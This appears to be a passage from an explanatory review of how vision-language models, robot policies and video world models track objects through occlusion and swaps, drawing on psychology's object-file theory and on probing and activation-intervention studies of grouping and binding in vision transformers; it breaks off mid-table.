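# How vision-language and robot models keep track of the same object over time

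## What it means for a model to keep track of an object

Three kinds of AI model now work from moving images. A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures or video together with text and answers in text. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often so that a robot can plan. Objects in a scene move, pass behind one another and leave the frame, so a model often has to treat an object visible now as the same one that was visible earlier. Psychologists have studied this ability in infants and adults for decades, and neural network researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

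Two identical mugs stand on a table. A camera films a key being put into one of them, where the rim then hides it. A hand lays a cloth over both mugs, slides them around underneath it, and lifts the cloth. To say where the key is, an observer needs to have kept track of three things: that the mugs still existed under the cloth (existence), where each one was (location), and which one held the key (identity).

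A model can easily represent some of these facts about an object without the others: that it exists, where it is, and which object it is. A model might represent that there are two mugs under the cloth without estimating their positions. It might have both positions right but have lost track of which mug has the key, like a person who looked away during a shell game. And if somebody carries the mug with the key out of the room, a model can still represent that the mug exists and which one it is, without representing where it has gone.

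If the cloth is thin enough to show two bumps as the mugs slide about, a careful observer can follow the mug that holds the key. If a rigid lid covers the mugs instead, the video gives no way to tell which one holds the key, and an observer can only guess between the two. A wrong answer therefore counts as a tracking failure only if the video contained the evidence needed to answer correctly.

Many tests use a single question that depends on all three. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a filmed cup game in which a lime sits under the middle of three identical mugs before a shuffle. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, answered that the lime had stayed in the middle. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model lost track of the mug during the shuffle or never tied the lime to a particular mug. The paper treats these as separate steps, binding an identity and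 then maintaining it. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates location from identity. Two boxes with different markings close over two different objects, trade places on the screen and open again, and a video model has to generate the ending. A model that puts each object back at its old screen position has kept both objects in existence and filled both places, but its ending is wrong because each object should have moved with its box.

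### Same object, same look, same kind

Numerical identity is the relation of being one and the same object. Two mugs of the same kind can look exactly alike without being numerically identical. A mug also remains the same object when its appearance changes, such as when its handle is chipped or it is painted blue. In ordinary language, "the same mug" can mean either that very mug or another one from the same box.

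Philosophers ask what makes an object the same individual over time, while psychologists ask what leads people to experience it as the same. *Object persistence in philosophy and psychology* (2007) points out that the same themes keep coming up in both inquiries, including continuity through space and time and survival through a change of properties. The psychological question is the useful one for AI models. Whoever filmed the mugs can find out which one has the key, but it is an open question whether anything inside the model corresponds to its being the same mug.

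Object permanence means representing that an object still exists while it cannot be seen. Tracking a visible object and recognising one that has returned can both be mistaken for it. Tracking a visible object doesn't require representing anything absent, because every frame shows the object close to its last position. Recognising a returning object requires memory, but the system need not use that memory while the object is hidden. For example, a system that compares each new object with stored images can recognise a mug when a cloth is lifted off it, without having represented the mug while it was covered. Infants seem to do more than this. They look longer at events in which a hidden object behaves impossibly, from about three and a half months in the earliest findings. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies the distinction to video models and concludes that tracking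 an object does not amount to object permanence.

### How the models take in a changing scene

Each of these models starts with an encoder that divides a frame into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of numbers. Video encoders often use one token for the same patch across several frames. In V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, a token covers two frames, or 0.27 seconds at the frame rate that Xie and Alanwar used.

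The grid of patches does not follow the outlines of objects. A mug covers several patches, shares some of them with the table, and covers different ones after it moves. The network therefore has to join features from separate patches into one object, a requirement that *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) stresses when it sets up its tests of a VLM. To keep track of the mug, the network also has to join features from different points in time.

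Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens and adds to the token a weighted mixture of their values, with the most weight on the closest matches. If earlier frames are still part of the input, a token from the present frame can draw on information about how things looked ten seconds ago. But this does not establish which earlier object is the same as which present one. The query from one of the mugs in the present frame will match both mugs in the earlier frame equally well, unless the vectors also encode position or something else that distinguishes the mugs.

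A VLM passes its visual tokens to a language model, which processes them in one sequence with the words of the question and writes the answer. It usually works from a sample of the frames. Yang and colleagues write the direct answer as f(V_S, q), where V_S is the set of sampled frames and q is the question. Sampling is a large part of the difficulty. If two identical mugs cross paths between one sampled frame and the next, those frames don't show whether the mugs swapped places.

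VLA policies have a more basic handicap. According to *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), many of them follow the form π(O_t, s_t, ℓ), where the action depends only on the current images O_t, the robot's state s_t and the instruction ℓ. If two different histories end with the same images, state and instruction, the policy must produce the same distribution over actions for both. Once the cloth is off and the key is out of sight below the rim, such a policy can only guess which mug to fetch, however good its vision is. *MomentMem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most VLA models use only the current observation or a short window, and that they struggle when the relevant evidence has left the view. Even a simple instruction like "move the cube back to where it was" requires memory of the cube's earlier position.

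Input length is less of a reason to leave out past video than it used to be. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) estimates that a minute of past video, at the sampling rates common in robot manipulation, takes up about 5,600 tokens in a model whose context window holds 262,000. A policy given this video may still not use it.

World models differ in what they predict. V-JEPA 2 pairs its encoder with a predictor. Training hides part of the video from the encoder, and the predictor infers the missing region's tokens from the visible ones. These predictions are vectors like those the encoder produces, not images. Cosmos-Predict1, from Nvidia, predicts the next discrete token of a video, and the video generators that Zhang and colleagues test produce the frames themselves. For all of these models, we can check for a hidden object in the output for a region or moment that the camera does not supply. If the predictor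 fills the covered region with a representation of bare table, it has lost track of the mugs, even if the encoder's tokens from earlier frames still represent them.

### Object files and visual indexes

Most hypotheses about what inside a network might keep track of an object come from research on human vision. Anne Treisman and colleagues introduced the term "object file" in 1983, and Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs built a theory around it in 1992. An object file is a temporary representation that continues to refer to one object while storing and updating information about it. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) still uses much the same definition.

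The classic evidence for object files comes from a naming task. A viewer sees two shapes with a letter in each. The letters vanish, the shapes move (in some versions they trade places), and then a letter appears in one of the shapes for the viewer to name. It may be that shape's original letter, the other shape's letter, or a new one. Viewers name an old letter faster than a new one even when it appears in the other shape. Object files aren't needed to explain this, because seeing an "S" leaves the general code for "S" active for a while. But viewers are faster still when the letter returns in its original shape. Kahneman and colleagues took this extra speed as evidence that the viewer had stored the letter in a file for that shape, and that the file had moved with the shape.

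Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a simpler mechanism, a small stock of internal pointers that he called visual indexes, or FINSTs (for "fingers of instantiation"). Each pointer sticks to a feature in the scene and follows it as it moves, without recording its properties. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) compares an index to a finger resting on an object, which gives the object's location and no other information about it.

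Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested the idea with ten identical white crosses on a black screen. At the start, one to five of the crosses flashed to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds, while viewers kept their eyes on a central square and pressed a key if a target briefly turned into a solid square. The crosses never came close enough together for their paths to become ambiguous. Viewers missed 9.3% of the target changes overall, and with five targets they responded correctly on 85.6% of trials.

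The design is valuable because only the continuous history of each cross shows whether it is a target. The crosses all look alike, so the current display does not show which are targets, and a snapshot of the opening display does not help because every cross has since moved. The one way to manage with stored snapshots is to update them constantly, by going to the last recorded position of a target, finding the nearest cross, recording its new position, and moving on to the next target. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that, even under generous assumptions, this serial routine should have reached about 40% at most in the displays of their second experiment, where viewers scored 87%.

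That is good evidence that people track several objects in parallel, but weaker evidence that they do it with a fixed set of pointers. Even in the first experiment, errors and reaction times rose with the number of targets. In later work that Peters and Kriegeskorte review, people could follow as many as eight objects if the objects moved slowly enough, which fits a resource divided among the objects better than a small, fixed number of pointers.

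Object files and indexes differ in how much they store, but theories of both kinds agree on an order of events. *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025) describes it as individuation before identification: vision picks out an object and follows it before recognising it as anything in particular. Kahneman and colleagues illustrated this with the onlookers in the film who take the thing in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, and mean the same thing by "it" throughout. There is experimental support. When an object passes behind a screen and comes out in a different colour, or even as a different sort of thing, viewers may still perceive a single object. In apparent motion, where two alternating still images look like one movement, the length of the path has an estimated fifteen times the influence of shape on which item seems to turn into which. Appearance does count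 for something, though. Viewers are more likely to perceive one object behind the screen if it looks similar before and after, and when two possible paths are about equally long, shape tips the balance. (Evidence about kinds, from infants and adults, complicates the order further.)

Philosophers disagree about what an object file consists of. Pylyshyn held that the part that fixes reference is only a pointer, a causal link without content. It does not represent the mug as anything, so it cannot misrepresent it. Echeverri argues instead, in *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2017), that object files are like pictures. Parts of the file stand for parts of the object, so a file can be more or less accurate. He keeps pointers, but only to pick out corners, bars and colours, which the visual system assembles into objects under constraints such as cohesion and continuity.

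On a descriptive view, an object file resembles a list. *What Is an Object File?* defends a version with discrete symbols for separate features and separate memory slots for colour, shape and so on. Cermeño-Aínsa (2026), in *Perceptual reference, object files and Molyneux’s Question*, adopts this view and repeats one finding in its favour, that features of the same category compete with each other in memory much more than features of different categories do, even when they belong to a single object. Block (2023), in *Let’s Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File*, argues that perception represents objects pictorially. He points out that effects of objecthood come in degrees. For instance, a rectangle with one side missing draws attention as an object less strongly than a complete one, which would be unexpected if the format for objects differed sharply from that of the rest of perception.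 He accepts that working memory is partly descriptive, and wants to drop the term "object file" because it covers both kinds of representation. Green, in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, rejects Block's arguments that object perception is pictorial throughout.

In a neural network, a vector of activations could serve as a pointer, a picture or a list, and none of this settles which. But it does suggest testing whether the vector changes when the object's colour changes, and whether the model follows a different object when an experimenter alters the vector.

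### Three accounts, and what each predicts

Translated into claims about models, these ideas give three accounts of how something seen now could count as the same thing seen before.

On the stored-trace account, the model keeps traces of how and where an object appeared earlier, such as tokens from past frames, and treats a current object as the same one if it matches those traces closely enough. A transformer with earlier frames in its input has such traces from the start. On the category-code account, the model carries forward only a representation of the kind of object, such as "mug" or "key", which is the same for every object of that kind.

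On the index account, the model marks an object with an internal tag that doesn't describe it, and attaches the object's features to the tag. This would also address an older difficulty, the binding problem, which *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates with fruit. If a network represents a red apple beside a green pear only by activating "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", it would represent a green apple beside a red pear in the same way. Attaching "red" and "apple" to one tag and "green" and "pear" to another removes the ambiguity.

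In their pure forms the accounts predict different behaviour:

| Case | Stored trace | Category code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical objects swap places | Appearance fits both equally and the old position points to the wrong one, so errors or guesses | Same code for both, so guesses | Correct, provided the model follows the motion without a break |
| An object changes appearance while moving continuously | The match weakens as the change grows, and a large change looks like a new object | Kept if the object stays within its kind, lost if it does not | Kept, with new features on the old tag |
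| Different-looking objects return after a gap | Correct, by matching their looks | Correct only if they are of different kinds | Lost, since no continuous path connects them |
| An object is inside a moving container | Placed where it was last visible | The kind is retained without a place | Correct if the tag passes to the container, otherwise lost |

In the last row, an index that attaches only to visible features has nothing to attach to once the key is in the mug. The model must work out the key's location from the mug's and update it as the mug moves. Zhang and colleagues identify this as more demanding than object permanence behind a fixed screen. This case also distinguishes existence from location unusually well, because a model can still represent the key as existing but treat it as left behind on the table.

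These accounts can be combined, as in Kahneman and colleagues' object file, which keeps reference to an object and attaches a record of its features. A model might use an index while the mugs are moving in view, fall back on a trace when an object returns after a long absence, and use a category code to narrow the search. A trace can also be hard to distinguish from an index. If the model updates the trace's position at every frame, the trace will pass the swap test as well as an index does, and the model's answers alone won't show which one it used. Altering the model's internal state might show the difference. If changing the stored colour makes the model follow the other mug, the model was using that colour to track the object.

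Some existing systems do not fit into a single column of the table. Assouel and colleagues find that a VLM tags objects independently of their colour and shape. Each tag consists of the object's position in a still image, so it is unclear what happens to the tag when the object moves. Yang and colleagues split the work between a tracker, which numbers the mugs, and a VLM. The VLM looks at the clip around the moment when the lime goes under a mug and reports that mug's number. The tracker then follows the numbered mug through the shuffle.

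## How probes and interventions test for a persisting object

A correct answer alone often doesn't show how a model kept track of an object, so researchers examine the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while producing an answer. They can use a probe to read a property from these vectors, or change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a property out of the activations

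A linear probe takes h, the activation of one token from a frame in which the cloth covers both mugs, and computes a vector of scores, ŷ = Wh + b. The matrix W has one row for each possible answer (say, "key on the left" and "key on the right"), b is a vector of constants, and the probe's output is the answer with the highest score. Researchers freeze the model, fit W and b on clips for which they know where the key is, and test the probe on new clips. If it does well, the key's location is linearly decodable from h.

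*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot policies, builds that qualification into a definition. Activations represent a property z (the paper's word is "realize") relative to a class V of permitted readouts and an error tolerance ε, if

inf over γ in V of E[d(γ(h), z)] ≤ ε.

Here γ(h) is the value a readout computes from the activation, d measures how far that value is from the true one, and E averages over situations. So the best permitted readout must have an average error of at most ε. A linear probe might locate a covered mug within five centimetres, while a larger network might locate it within one centimetre from the same tokens. If V contained every possible network, the definition would be far too broad, since even the raw pixels of the clip would count as representing where the key is.

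Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, rely mainly on linear probes, which show what information is available in a video encoder without much further computation. They average a clip's tokens before probing, which can hide where in the frame the information is, so they also use a stronger probe that keeps the patches separate. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) recommends comparing probes of increasing capacity. If only the largest probe succeeds, the information may still be present, but in a form that takes more computation to extract.

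Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's representations, then trained the same kinds of probes to predict a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, so the second probe's high score on the real task is much weaker evidence that the language model encodes parts of speech.

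For a video model, a control task could give each mug design an arbitrary label that stays fixed across clips. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks in general assume the representation offers no help with random labels. The paper's own probe reached 74.48% on such labels, although a separate comparison had shown it to be the most selective of those tested. A mug's design is easy to read from its tokens, so a probe could do well on the control task without being especially powerful. It also helps to run the probe on an untrained copy of the network, since *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that some of the quantities a small transformer might have used for arithmetic were highly decodable before any training.

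### Changing the activations

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words. A linear probe identified whether a word was the first in a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But BERT's word predictions were just as accurate after they erased this information, possibly because an earlier layer had already used it.

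Conversely, a token can affect a model's answer even when probes decode it poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count shapes, then moved activations between an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them removed. In the last layers, probes could read the count from a shape's token more than 90% of the time, but moving that token did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count much less accurately, yet moving the token of the shape common to both images from the two-shape image to the other made the model answer two instead of one.

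The crudest intervention is to replace the activations at some tokens with their average over many inputs, which removes information specific to this clip. If the model then loses track of the mug, those tokens mattered. All three accounts predict this result if the tokens held the information the model was using, so averaging helps locate that information but does little to show what it is.

An interchange intervention is more informative. The experimenter runs the model on a source clip x′ and saves an activation from layer ℓ, then runs the model on a base clip x, replaces that layer's activation with the saved one (h_ℓ(x) ← h_ℓ(x′)), and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the answer changes to match the source clip, the saved activation carried information that the model uses. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which this happens. *Causal Abstraction*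 (2023) gives the formal theory and is the source of the terms "base" and "source".

A well-chosen pair of pictures and questions can also show what the swapped activation carried. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of three coloured squares and questions about the colour of one square. In its example, the answer for the base picture is red. The source question is about the square in the third position, which is black in the source picture and blue in the base picture. If the model answers "red" after the swap, the activation carried nothing relevant. If it answers "blue", the activation carried a position, and if it answers "black", the activation carried the colour itself. The same design would work for moving objects, with a tag for each object instead of a position.

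Erasure removes chosen directions from an activation h. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses the formula h′ = h − αPh, where P projects onto the directions that a probe relies on, and α = 1 removes them entirely. Erasing any directions can do damage, so the results need to be compared with those from erasing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT work and erased grammatical dependencies with the original method, which removes hundreds of directions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 8.74%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.67%, so the first drop can't be attributed to losing the dependencies. With two more precise methods, accuracy fell to 79.49% and 86.82%,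 while removing random directions left it at about 94%. These drops do suggest that BERT uses the dependencies.

Finally, researchers can add a direction to a model's activations, which is called steering. For a hidden key, the direction might be the average difference between activations from clips with the key on the left and those from clips with it on the right. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) writes the edit as h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂, where h is the original activation, d̂ is the direction scaled to length one, and c sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. Its test supports a causal claim only if the direction makes the target answer more likely than an alternative, the alternative's direction reverses this, and random directions do neither. The random pushes must be as long as the chosen one because any large enough push can take an activation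 outside the range that later layers can handle. If random pushes change as many answers as the chosen direction does, the size of the push explains the result.

Suppose a key is in a red mug, a blue bowl stands beside it, and both move under a cloth. While they are covered, an experimenter edits what the model has stored about the mug. The accounts predict different choices when the cloth comes off:

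| Edit | Stored trace | Category code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed from red to blue | Switches to the bowl, if colour weighs enough in the match | Still the mug | Still the mug, perhaps with the wrong colour reported |
| Kind changed from mug to bowl | Little change, as long as the stored look is intact | Switches to the bowl | Still the mug, perhaps under the wrong name |
| Tags of the two containers exchanged | Still the mug | Still the mug | Switches to the bowl |
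| Random change of equal size | Still the mug | Still the mug | Still the mug |

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents directions that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added, so the direction a probe finds may not be the right one to use for an edit. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 spreads an object's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, so an edit to only one of them could fail even though the model represents the motion.

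In robots, an intervention can have the opposite effect from the one expected. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that changing a policy's internal estimate of its wrist angle made it turn the wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit, because the policy was correcting an error that existed only in its activations.

### An interchange with two identical cups

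The numbers in this example are invented. Two clips show the same shuffle of the same two identical, opaque cups. They differ only at the start, where the ball goes under the left cup in one clip and under the right cup in the other. An experimenter makes 200 such pairs that the model answers correctly. For each pair, the experimenter runs the first clip and replaces the tokens that cover the cups in the middle of the shuffle with those from the second clip. The answer flips in 140 pairs, or 70%.

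The control swap uses tokens from a third clip, which has the ball under the same cup as in the first clip but different lighting. This clip is chosen so that the activations change by about as much as in the original swap. In the control, 16 answers (8%) flip, so disturbing the tokens is evidently not enough to change most answers. The 62-point difference between the two swaps is evidence that the cup tokens carry information about which cup has the ball.

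The control still leaves open the possibility that the swap merely destroyed the information about the ball. In that case, the model would have had to guess, and with two cups about half of its answers would have flipped. The observed rate of 70% is higher, but a third cup would make a cleaner test. If the swap transferred the information, the new answers would favor the cup indicated by the source clip instead of being spread over all three.

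It also matters which frames the experimenter swaps. Replacing every token from the opening frames at an early layer amounts to showing the model the other clip, so a flip would be expected. The experimenter has to swap tokens from frames after the ball has disappeared. But if this later swap has no effect, the model may still have kept track of the ball, because its later layers may use information from the opening frames of the first clip, which are still in the input.

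Because the cups are identical, a category code or a stored appearance can't fully explain the model's correct answers. If the edit flips an answer, it also shows where and when the model holds the information. To distinguish an index from a trace whose position the model keeps updating, the experimenter would also need to edit the position alone.

### Decodable but unused: the case of diagrams

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, applied probes and interventions to the same VLM, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. Their images are simple, static diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows, but the study shows how much a probe's results can differ from the model's answers. The model named the colour of node A correctly 95.5% of the time. It scored 53.9% on which way the arrow between A and B points and 55.9% on whether a path leads from A to B, with chance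 at 50% for both.

Linear probes could nevertheless read both properties from the model's activations. The evidence for paths is weak because the probes beat chance only slightly. The study also counts any accuracy above chance as a success, and for image tokens it reports the best position in each layer, which favours positions that scored well by luck. But the pattern recurred on flowcharts, where the model was exactly at chance on both questions and the probes again beat chance.

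To test whether the model uses the information a probe can decode, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the activation at every position where a probe beat chance with the average over all images and positions. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions. For the shape of node A, accuracy fell by 46.7 points more than in the control halfway through the vision encoder, and by 55.7 points more near its end. In the language model, the extra loss was 52.0 points at the first layer, 10.4 in the middle and zero at the last layer they tested. The shape was still about as decodable from the image tokens at that last layer, but earlier layers had evidently already extracted the information required for the answer.

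For arrow direction, the replacement made a difference of less than two points, which is uninformative because the model's accuracy was already near chance and could not fall much further. The number of arrows could be decoded at almost every position, so the targeted and random replacements covered the same tokens and the difference between them was zero. When Yoshida and colleagues replaced only the half of the positions where decoding worked better, accuracy fell by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than in the control in every layer except the last.

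Their first probes also relied on a shortcut. Some reached 100% accuracy on node A's colour by reading the colour of the patch they were given, without establishing that the patch belonged to node A. The fix was to add training images without a node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

### What can pass for persistence

A tracking probe can take a similar shortcut if it receives a picture of the target along with the model's tokens. It can then find the target by matching its appearance, so its success would show only that the tokens describe what is visible now. Testing the probe on clips where the target is missing, or where a second object looks identical, would reveal this shortcut.

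A large probe can also do part of the tracking itself. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) used two probes to locate blocks outside a camera's view. A linear probe on single cells of a model's memory located 66% of the blocks, and a network of seven million parameters that took in the whole memory located 89%.

Behavioural tests can also mislead when objects look different, because a model can recognise the target at the end without having followed it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) report that Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on an existing set of cup games but only about 31% on the clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

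The false positive most specific to video comes from attention. In an encoder such as V-JEPA 2's, every token can draw on every other token in the clip, so a token that covers a closed box can contain information about the ball inside, copied from frames in which the ball was visible. Xie and Alanwar read a closed box's contents from its tokens with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 for the full 3.5 seconds after the event. They point out that this result holds within a single attention window and does not show that the model maintains a state from one window to the next. Attention can also carry information backwards in time. If the box opened at the end of the clip, which never happens in their clips, information about its contents could be copied from later tokens to earlier ones.

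A probe can thus decode a ball's location, and the model can even use that location to answer, without the model having carried it over time. To test whether the model carries it over, the experimenter has to move the window forward until no frame in it shows the ball, pass on only the model's own stored state, and then repeat the probe and the swap. A model that keeps nothing beyond its window cannot pass this test, because it no longer has any evidence of where the ball is.

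## How image patches are grouped into one object

An encoder may put a mug's rim and its handle in different patches. If a model doesn't represent that these patches belong together, it has no representation of the mug to carry from one frame to the next, though it might still follow a single curved edge. Suppose a video shows a key going into the mug over the rim, and later only the handle sticks out from under a cloth. The model can use the handle to find the key only if it has represented the rim and the handle as parts of one object.

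Grouping is easier to test than persistence because it can be studied in still images. Most of the work is on vision transformers (ViTs), the usual encoders in VLMs. An ordinary ViT has no built-in component for grouping, unlike slot models, which give each object its own vector, so it must learn any grouping during training.

### Pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for grouping by asking whether two patches belong to the same object. They ran frozen ViTs on photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with labelled object outlines, and trained probes to answer from the tokens x and y of the two patches. They compared several kinds of probe, where σ turns a score into a probability:

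- A linear probe, σ(Wx + Wy + b), scores each patch separately and adds the scores.
- A quadratic probe, σ(xᵀWy + b), multiplies features of one patch by features of the other. A "diagonal" version only multiplies each feature by its counterpart.
- Pointwise probes first assign each patch to an object class, or to an individual object, and then check whether the two assignments agree.

The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. Its lead over the class probe suggests that the tokens encode more than what kind of thing each patch shows. Its lead over the linear probe is little evidence about the encoder, because no linear probe of this form could do the task. The linear probe adds up a separate score for each patch, so if it answers "yes" for two patches of mug A and for two patches of mug B, it must also answer "yes" for at least some pairs with one patch from each mug.

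Accuracy depended on how the encoder had been trained:

| Encoder | Training task | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Match outputs for different views of an image | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predict image labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
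| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstruct hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Setting a threshold on the distance between the two embeddings gives 77.16% accuracy, which is higher than the probe's accuracy on MAE. In DINOv2-Large, the same-object signal emerges in the middle layers and peaks around layer 18 of 24. Accuracy for CLIP and the supervised model hardly changes with depth, so the position of their best layers means little. CLIP may also have been at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues cut each enlarged photograph into several crops to give it the same patches as DINOv2, and patches in different crops could not exchange information.

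These accuracies also hide how much the answer depends on distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained the same kind of probe and looked only at pairs from one object. In DINOv3, a newer model in the DINO family, the average probability of a "same" answer fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The curve fits

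P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ ≈ 5.5 sets how quickly the signal fades, and c ≈ 0.43 is the level at which it settles. Large objects suffer most. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

Some fading is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. It need not prevent grouping, since a network could in principle link distant parts of an object through the patches between them. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) found a mechanism that could provide such links. Some attention heads (units that each compute their own attention pattern), mostly in the first four layers, attend strongly between neighbouring patches when an outline continues from one into the next. The paper's images show two blobs identical in shape, colour and texture. Probes did better on intact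 blobs than on versions whose patches had been rotated or rearranged to break up the outline, although they stayed well above chance on both.

### Does the encoder use the grouping?

Li and colleagues treat the projection of a token through the probe's matrix W as the token's "binding" part. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled these parts among the patches of each image and retrained simple readouts to outline objects. The score for outlining kinds of things fell from 44.14% to 39.20%, and the score for individual objects fell from 35.14% to 28.19%. Shuffling half of the patches caused smaller drops. The disruption also made the model worse at its training task, raising the loss from 0.6182 to 0.6749.

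When Li and colleagues instead gave all patches of an object the average binding part for that object, the individual-object score rose to 37.02%. This is some evidence that the projection carries grouping information. But the experiment lacks a control that shuffles an equally large, unrelated part of the activations, and random edits can do a lot of damage, as the previous section showed. Li and colleagues say they have not established that binding causes the later performance. Their other evidence that the model uses this information is a weak correlation in the middle layers, about 0.16 to 0.20, between the probe's score for a pair of patches and the attention between them.

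Tartaglini and Lepori intervened earlier in the process, replacing the outputs of the five attention heads most sensitive to continuous outlines with averages. The probe then often lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This difference was usually smaller when they replaced the outputs of random heads instead. So the outline-sensitive heads seem to help produce the grouping signal, at least in many of the models, though the experiment doesn't show what later layers do with it.

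### Two identical objects in one picture

Tracking is hard when two objects look the same. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In middle layers it picked out the individual car, and in late layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. In a simpler image with just the two identical cars and the boat, scores for pairs of patches with one on each car stayed near 0 before layer 12 and had a strong peak at 1 by the last layer.

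This demonstration used a couple of constructed images, but Singal found a related weakness in photographs. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. The gap remained after matching for distance and object size, and was about twice what plain similarity between tokens would produce.

Li and colleagues attribute the merging of the two cars in later layers to a loss of position information. A transformer can treat two identical patches differently only by using their positions. In a separate probe, each patch's coordinates were much harder to read from layer 21 onward, around where the two cars became hard to tell apart.

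Position could also explain another of their results. They placed four identical cars in an image and subtracted the tokens of one car from the matching tokens of the others. The differences formed three clean clusters, one for each of the other cars. They interpret these clusters as evidence of a compact code for individual objects. But each car is also at a fixed offset from the first, so a code for location alone could produce the same clusters.

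*Objects as Addresses* (2026) suggests that the late layers still separate identical objects, more in their attention than in the content of their tokens. It compares patches on objects of the same category in the same photograph, and balances the pairs so that distance and direction don't reveal whether two patches are on the same object. It scores each comparison by AUC, the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, where guessing scores 0.5. In eight encoders, similarity between tokens reached only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best comparison of queries, keys or attention patterns within a single head reached 0.62 to 0.81.

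MAE did as well as any encoder on this test, with one head at 0.81. Singal had found it close to chance, as had Li and colleagues, who concluded that only some kinds of training teach binding. The models and tests differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but MAE's earlier low scores may partly reflect where in the model the probes were applied.

In these heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region of the image. The paper calls the average of the positions a patch attends to its address:

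μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j and pⱼ is the position of patch j. A person's head and torso look different but have similar addresses. In DINOv2, comparing addresses separated parts of the same person from parts of different people with an AUC of 0.935, against 0.651 for comparing tokens. Pixel-identical copies of a zebra had different addresses at layer 10 of 12. When one copy was in a new place, its address was too, while the other copy's address barely changed.

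This address resembles an index in that it ignores appearance, but it refers to a place in the image. Its role is also limited. In 215 photographs, experimenters took a patch on one person and replaced the region-selecting part of its query with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. The head's attention moved to the second person, while an equally large random change mostly left it in place. Later heads still attended more to the first person, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the rest of the network grouped the patch with.

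### Which features go together

Knowing which patches belong together is different from knowing which features do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding through two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F records which features are present anywhere in a scene, and the object code O records which combinations of features are present as objects. Two scenes can share the first and differ in the second:

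| | Red mug and blue bowl | Blue mug and red bowl |
|---|---|---|
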